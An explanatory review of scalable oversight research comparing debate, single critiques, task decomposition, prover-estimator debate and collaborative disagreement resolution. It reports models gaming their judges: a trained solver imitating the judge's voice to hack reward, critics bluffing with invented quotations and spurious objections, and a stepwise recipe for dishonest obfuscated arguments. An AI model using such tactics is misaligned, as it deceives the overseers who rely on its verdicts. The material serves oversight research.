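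The reader who questioned the score also objected that the May format is not really debate. A critic who can agree, and who wins when both sides are right, seemed to them more like "a scaffolded grader" than an opponent. The team accepted that its format is not adversarial and said it wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial formats under training. The objection is a good one, but the format is useful for a report on critiques because it isolates an honest second opinion. Another reader pointed out that the critic and the judge always came from the same model family and might miss the same errors. The team thought this likely and promised experiments with mixed families.

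Carro and colleagues cite an earlier finding that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge. In their own experiment, the smallest listed judge, Gemma-3-4B, got much worse after reading debates between copies of a far stronger model, so a large gap in ability is not enough for debate to help. They did not measure whether their judges checked the arguments. Elasky and colleagues warn that their test does not apply directly to debates in which researchers assign the sides, as Carro and colleagues did.

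No other group appears to have repeated the five comparisons, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a similar format in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using verdicts from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In one condition the judge saw only the solution. In another, the model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution.

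Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, for example by adding comments that imitated the judge's voice, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge kept telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think avoiding the later collapse in accuracy matters more than the small gain at the peak.

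In preliminary runs with the normal judge, letting the solver reply to the critic did not help, as in the May study. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. With this judge the reply did help, and accuracy was almost the same as with the normal judge and one critique. In the transcripts, the critic learned to bluff against the weakened judge, inventing quotations and claiming that the solver had misread the question. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the solver could reply, which may be why the reply helped. A rebuttal may therefore be useful mainly when the critic has learned to bluff.

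The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. The May critics were free to agree with a solution and gained nothing from a false objection, but they would not have remained so willing to agree under this reward. The DeepMind team also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because without a limit the critic won almost every case by writing long ones.

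Kenton and colleagues summarise two further 2026 studies with mixed results. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several drafts as a stand-in for training, and found that adding critic rounds improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little. Wells and colleagues trained a model on easier mathematics and found that solutions improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

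Two smaller experiments by the DeepMind team are directly relevant to the method from the May study, in which an untrained critic comments once and the judge decides. In preliminary runs, a ready-made critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The team also trained a critic on the correct labels. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones well before it could persuade the judge, and it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

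## Checking every part of a task or only the disputed part

A judge who reads one critique checks the flaw the critic names and often little else. Under task decomposition, judges check every part. Irving and colleagues describe decomposition and debate as ways of working through the same tree of questions, in which each question splits into smaller ones until a person can answer the smallest directly. Decomposition collects an answer to each of these smallest questions, the leaves of the tree. The main answer depends on the whole tree, but debaters argue down one branch, and the judge sees only the leaf they reach.

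### One tree and two ways through it

Suppose a model reads a 1,024-page contract for a tenant and reports that no page allows the landlord to raise the rent. Repeatedly halving the contract produces single pages after ten rounds, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024.

With decomposition, people read all 1,024 pages of the contract. In a debate, an opponent says which half contains a clause on raising the rent, then which half of that half, and after ten choices the judge reads one page. Doubling the contract's length would add 1,024 pages of reading to decomposition but only one choice to the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a debate of practical length can settle a question, the judge needs to look up only a few items in the transcript, and their number grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

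The two methods go wrong in different ways. Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance of misjudging a page and the errors are independent. The chance that all 1,024 readings are right is

0.999<sup>1024</sup> ≈ 0.36

If the model's report is true and one reader's objection is enough to reject it, the readers will wrongly reject it about 64% of the time. Having three readers check each page and taking a majority vote would cut the error rate to about three in a million per page. All the verdicts would then be right 99.7% of the time, but this would take 3,072 readings. The improvement depends on the readers' errors being independent. If a clause is worded so that most people misread it, a majority vote would not correct the mistake.

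Decomposition rarely accepts a false report, because someone reads the page with the clause and has only a 0.1% chance of missing it. In the debate, the judge reads one page and almost certainly judges it correctly, but the opponent must first pick the correct half ten times in a row. An opponent who picks correctly 99% of the time reaches the right page in about 90% of debates. At 90% per choice, this falls to 35%, and an opponent who guesses reaches it in one debate out of 1,024. Decomposition therefore tends to err by rejecting true claims, and debate by accepting false ones when the opponent doesn't find the flaw.

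Checking only the disputed part of a task can replace checking all of it only if the debaters cannot change their claims along the way. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Shown six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the dishonest program had to name its digit at the start, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. When the dishonest program could win by getting the classifier to choose any wrong digit, the honest one won 74.4%. The programs could not lie about a pixel, and they searched thousands of continuations before each move with full access to the classifier, so the result describes nearly ideal play in a very small game.

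Debate can also use a shallower tree. If the judge can compare two holiday destinations, a debate finds the best of 1,024 in two rounds, since one agent names a place and the other wins by naming a better one. Amplification, the training scheme built on decomposition, would need about ten levels of pairwise comparisons. Irving and colleagues attribute the difference to who chooses the subquestions. In amplification, people or a model that imitates them choose the subquestions, while a debater looks for the objection that wins, which may be one that no person would have thought of. Irving and colleagues add that debate loses this advantage if the model choosing amplification's subquestions is trained to expose errors.

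Some errors cannot be found by checking any single leaf. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation with random noise. A dishonest agent could choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely, just as no single toss looks suspicious in a record of a thousand heads. A judge who sees only one step cannot notice the pattern, though someone who saw all the steps together could.

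### When neither debater can find the flaw

The calculation for the contract assumed that the opponent can tell which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this assumption often fails. They ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and improved the rules whenever a dishonest tactic worked. For example, to counter ambiguous wording, they proposed saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement, so the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy does not know which branch the debate has taken, so it cannot choose whichever meaning suits that branch.

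They found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, both debaters know the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number used as a cryptography challenge. Quick tests prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, but there is no known fast way to find them. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can pick some number X and argue that it has no prime factors below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the opponent splits that range again.

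Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so that failing to name a factor proves nothing. The physics questions worried them more, because there the honest and dishonest arguments looked alike. A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument as follows:

1. Start with the answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
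2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would claim.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat many times.

If the answer is wrong and each of ten independent subclaims has an even chance of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. The argument therefore almost certainly contains a false subclaim, but neither the judge nor the argument's author knows which one it is.

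Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano laid out two partial examples, each with about 30 questions and less than half the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at the leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater. Whichever side is honest, the judge sees a long argument that one debater calls sound and the other believes contains a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is right.

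Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument from such a debate if it is short enough for a debater to find a single flaw by searching, or if only many flaws would make it fail. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

The problem affects decomposition too, unless people check every leaf. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this is often impossible. The version of a computation that a person could check step by step may be too long for an AI system to write out, although the system's own version is short. Amplification avoids writing out the long version by letting the model answer the subquestions, but a model that could not find the false step in a debate may also miss it when answering them.

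*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposes that the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win without needing more computing power than its opponent, and the person needs to check very little. In the contract example, the models would have to produce a finding for every page, and the tenant would read only one. The method therefore works only when the full argument is short enough for the models to write out.

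### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branching tree but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover states its answer to a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states how likely "yes" is.
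2. The prover splits the claim under discussion into subclaims, and says whether the estimator's probability for that claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

The prover earns points when the estimator's probabilities at one level disagree with those at the level above and the prover correctly predicted the direction of the error. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the estimator's next set of probabilities.

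Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same one level down, the error shrinks to one point. The prover gets almost no reward, and the estimator doesn't have to find the false subclaim.

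An honest prover has the opposite problem, because an estimator can defeat a true claim by doubting every part of it a little. The protocol therefore requires what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and let z′ be answers in which each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P(conclusion from z′ ≠ conclusion from z) ≤ ρε

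A small ρ means that slightly unreliable answers cannot do much damage. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The contract claim is much more fragile because a single bad page overturns it. If the model splits the contract into 1,024 pages at once, ρ is 1,024. If the model splits it in half each time, ρ is 2 at each of the ten levels.

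Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a tree with d levels. They state them as averages over a set of questions and use the expected payoff to the prover:

- If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the splits are stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> against any estimator.
- For any prover, there is an estimator with comparable computing power that limits the prover to p/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η. Here p is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a small margin that the estimator can reduce with more computation.

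A prover that is usually right can therefore earn more than one that is often wrong, so training should push towards right answers. Only the guarantee for the honest prover needs stability. The protocol rejects a true claim if only a fragile argument can support it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this erring on the side of safety, since the protocol cannot distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones.

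The guarantees are practical only if each claim splits into a few subclaims, because the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction needs access to the correct answers, so in practice training would have to find the estimator. A July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability did not support the proof. The paper recommends experiments but does not report any.

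### The cost of fragile arguments

Four of the same researchers later published a simpler protocol and a limit that no similar protocol can beat (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*). The prover splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The opponent then either shows that the argument is too fragile, in which case the prover loses, or randomly picks a subclaim to examine next, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims combine.

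For example, suppose a claim holds if most of 99 papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of those 66 do not support it, so checking one at random has at least that chance of exposing a false statement. If the prover instead says that only 50 of the 99 papers do, a single mistake would overturn the claim, and the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile.

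At each level, the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying on a false branch, so its chance over a debate of d levels is at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. Suppose each of the 99 papers rests on 99 others, and each of those on 99 more. This three-level tree has 970,299 leaves, but with ρ = 4, one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64. About 190 debates would be enough to expose it 95% of the time.

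This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee holds for every question, not only on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the best estimator depends on the prover it faces, which makes training harder.

The theory assumes that the final human judge is always right. If that judge were wrong 0.1% of the time, a true claim would fail at least one of 190 debates about 17% of the time. Repeating the debate therefore brings back some of the false alarms seen with the 1,024 readers.

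Li and colleagues also prove that every protocol of this kind needs on the order of ρ<sup>d</sup> human judgements. For the contract, that is about 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, so debate saves nothing over reading every page. This count includes the opponent's questions about what a person would say as well as the judge's, so an opponent with no other way of telling a good page from a bad one has to search. In the earlier calculation, the judge read only one page because the opponent already knew where the clause was. Debate's efficiency depends on the opponent's ability to find the flaw. Without that ability, only arguments that can survive some errors can be checked with few human judgements.

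An opponent may be unnecessary when an argument can survive errors. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives a protocol with only one model, for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers is wrong. It needs on the order of 1/ε human answers and catches a false result at least half the time, provided that the model has limited computing power. This protocol doesn't help with the contract either, because one wrong page changes the result.

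### Two models looking for the point that divides them

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol that also focuses on the disputed part of a question but has the models cooperate. Two models start with different answers. In each turn, they look for the crux (the premise, step or subquestion behind their disagreement), and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

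The researchers took expert-level questions from three collections and kept 620 on which the two models disagreed and one was right. They used two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Help given to the judge | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
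| None | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Two separate consultancies | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| No judge: always take the stronger model's answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of models, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. But debate is a weak comparison here, because judges scored only 49.2% after a debate. One of the two answers was always right, so guessing would score 50%. Two consultancies with no exchange between the models also did better than debate.

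Always trusting the stronger model, without using the protocols, was the best simple strategy, at 64.6%. But disagreement resolution added information when neither model was stronger overall. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on samples in which each model was right about half the time, so always trusting one of them would score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% across the twelve combinations and beat debate in eleven.

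Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason sincerely. They write that debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is fundamentally dishonest, but that is doubtful. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model can talk an honest one into changing its answer, so that the judge hears two models agree, whereas an honest model in a debate keeps objecting to the end and the judge hears the objection.

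The researchers needed the answer key to select questions that only one model answered correctly. An overseer cannot make that selection, and the protocol has no disagreement to examine when both models give the same wrong answer.

The judge had little effect on the result. Suppose the models end up agreeing on the right answer for a share T of the questions and still disagree on a share D, and the judge picks correctly in a share s of those disagreements. If the judge accepts every agreement, then

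accuracy ≈ T + sD

With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models reached agreement on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times. D was therefore about 2%, and accuracy would have been only two points higher with a perfect judge of the remaining disputes than with the worst possible one. The two judges also scored within four points of each other on every set of questions after disagreement resolution, but they scored 69.2% and 46.8% after a debate between GLM and Kimi on graduate-level science questions.

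This independence means that the experiment measures how often two models persuade each other of the right answer, with almost no oversight, although Jiang and colleagues present it as an advantage for a developer with only a weak judge. In more than a third of the cases with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the models agreed on the wrong answer and the judge approved it. Claude and GPT-4o did worst on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set, where disagreement resolution scored about 38% with either judge, while the two separate consultancies scored 57% to 58%.

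Jiang and colleagues also offer a proof that disagreement resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence is accurate. They measure accuracy of confidence with a score β, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if its answer was right and 0 if not). The proof guarantees only that

T ≥ 1 − 8β

which says nothing once β reaches 1/8. Weighting the published scores by how often each kind of decision occurred gives about 0.24 to 0.27 for the four models. A model that always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. On these disputed questions the models could hardly tell when they were right, so the advantage over debate is an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain.

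Debate did better relative to disagreement resolution when the judge was stronger. For the pair of GPT-4o and Claude, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided scores. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by about three points with the other two.

### A direct test of decomposition

In the studies by Jiang, Khan, Kenton, Elasky, Jain and their colleagues, judges did not check the parts of an answer separately. Ought's film-review judges did, but none of them read a whole debate. A small experiment could compare the methods on the same answers.

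It would use about 240 answers, half of them right, each divided into eight parts. The wrong answers would each have one known flaw in one part. Short programs are suitable, because researchers can test that the division has changed nothing. One weak model would act as the judge throughout and accept or reject each answer after one of these kinds of help:

- none
- the proposer's defence of the answer (consultancy)
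- a critic's note on the part it considers most doubtful
- the same note with a reply from the proposer (debate)
- eight separate checks, each of one part, with the answer rejected if any part fails (decomposition)

Another condition should take the majority of eight unaided verdicts, to control for the extra judging effort that decomposition uses. The experiment needs fewer than 5,000 calls to the judge. If two methods give different results on 30% of the answers, 240 answers are enough to detect a ten-point difference in accuracy about 80% of the time.

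The tree argument predicts how the comparison would turn out. Let f be the share of sound parts that the judge wrongly rejects, m the share of flawed parts that it wrongly accepts, and c the chance that the critic names the flawed part. For simplicity, suppose that after a critique or a debate the judge checks only the part the critic named. Decomposition accepts a right answer with probability (1 − f)<sup>8</sup> and a wrong one with probability m(1 − f)<sup>7</sup>. With a critic, the judge accepts a right answer with probability 1 − f and a wrong one with probability

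cm + (1 − c)(1 − f)

The table shows the results for f = 5% and m = 20%.

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 66% | 14% | 76% |
| Critic finds the flaw 90% of the time | 95% | 28% | 84% |
| Critic finds the flaw 70% of the time | 95% | 43% | 76% |
| Critic guesses among the eight parts | 95% | 86% | 55% |

With this judge, decomposition and a critic who finds the flaw 70% of the time have the same balanced accuracy, though decomposition accepts a third as many wrong answers and uses eight times as many judgements. Researchers could measure f, m and c in the experiment itself and check whether the judge's verdicts match the prediction. If judges do worse after a debate than the formula predicts, the arguments must be misleading them about a part they could have judged correctly on its own.
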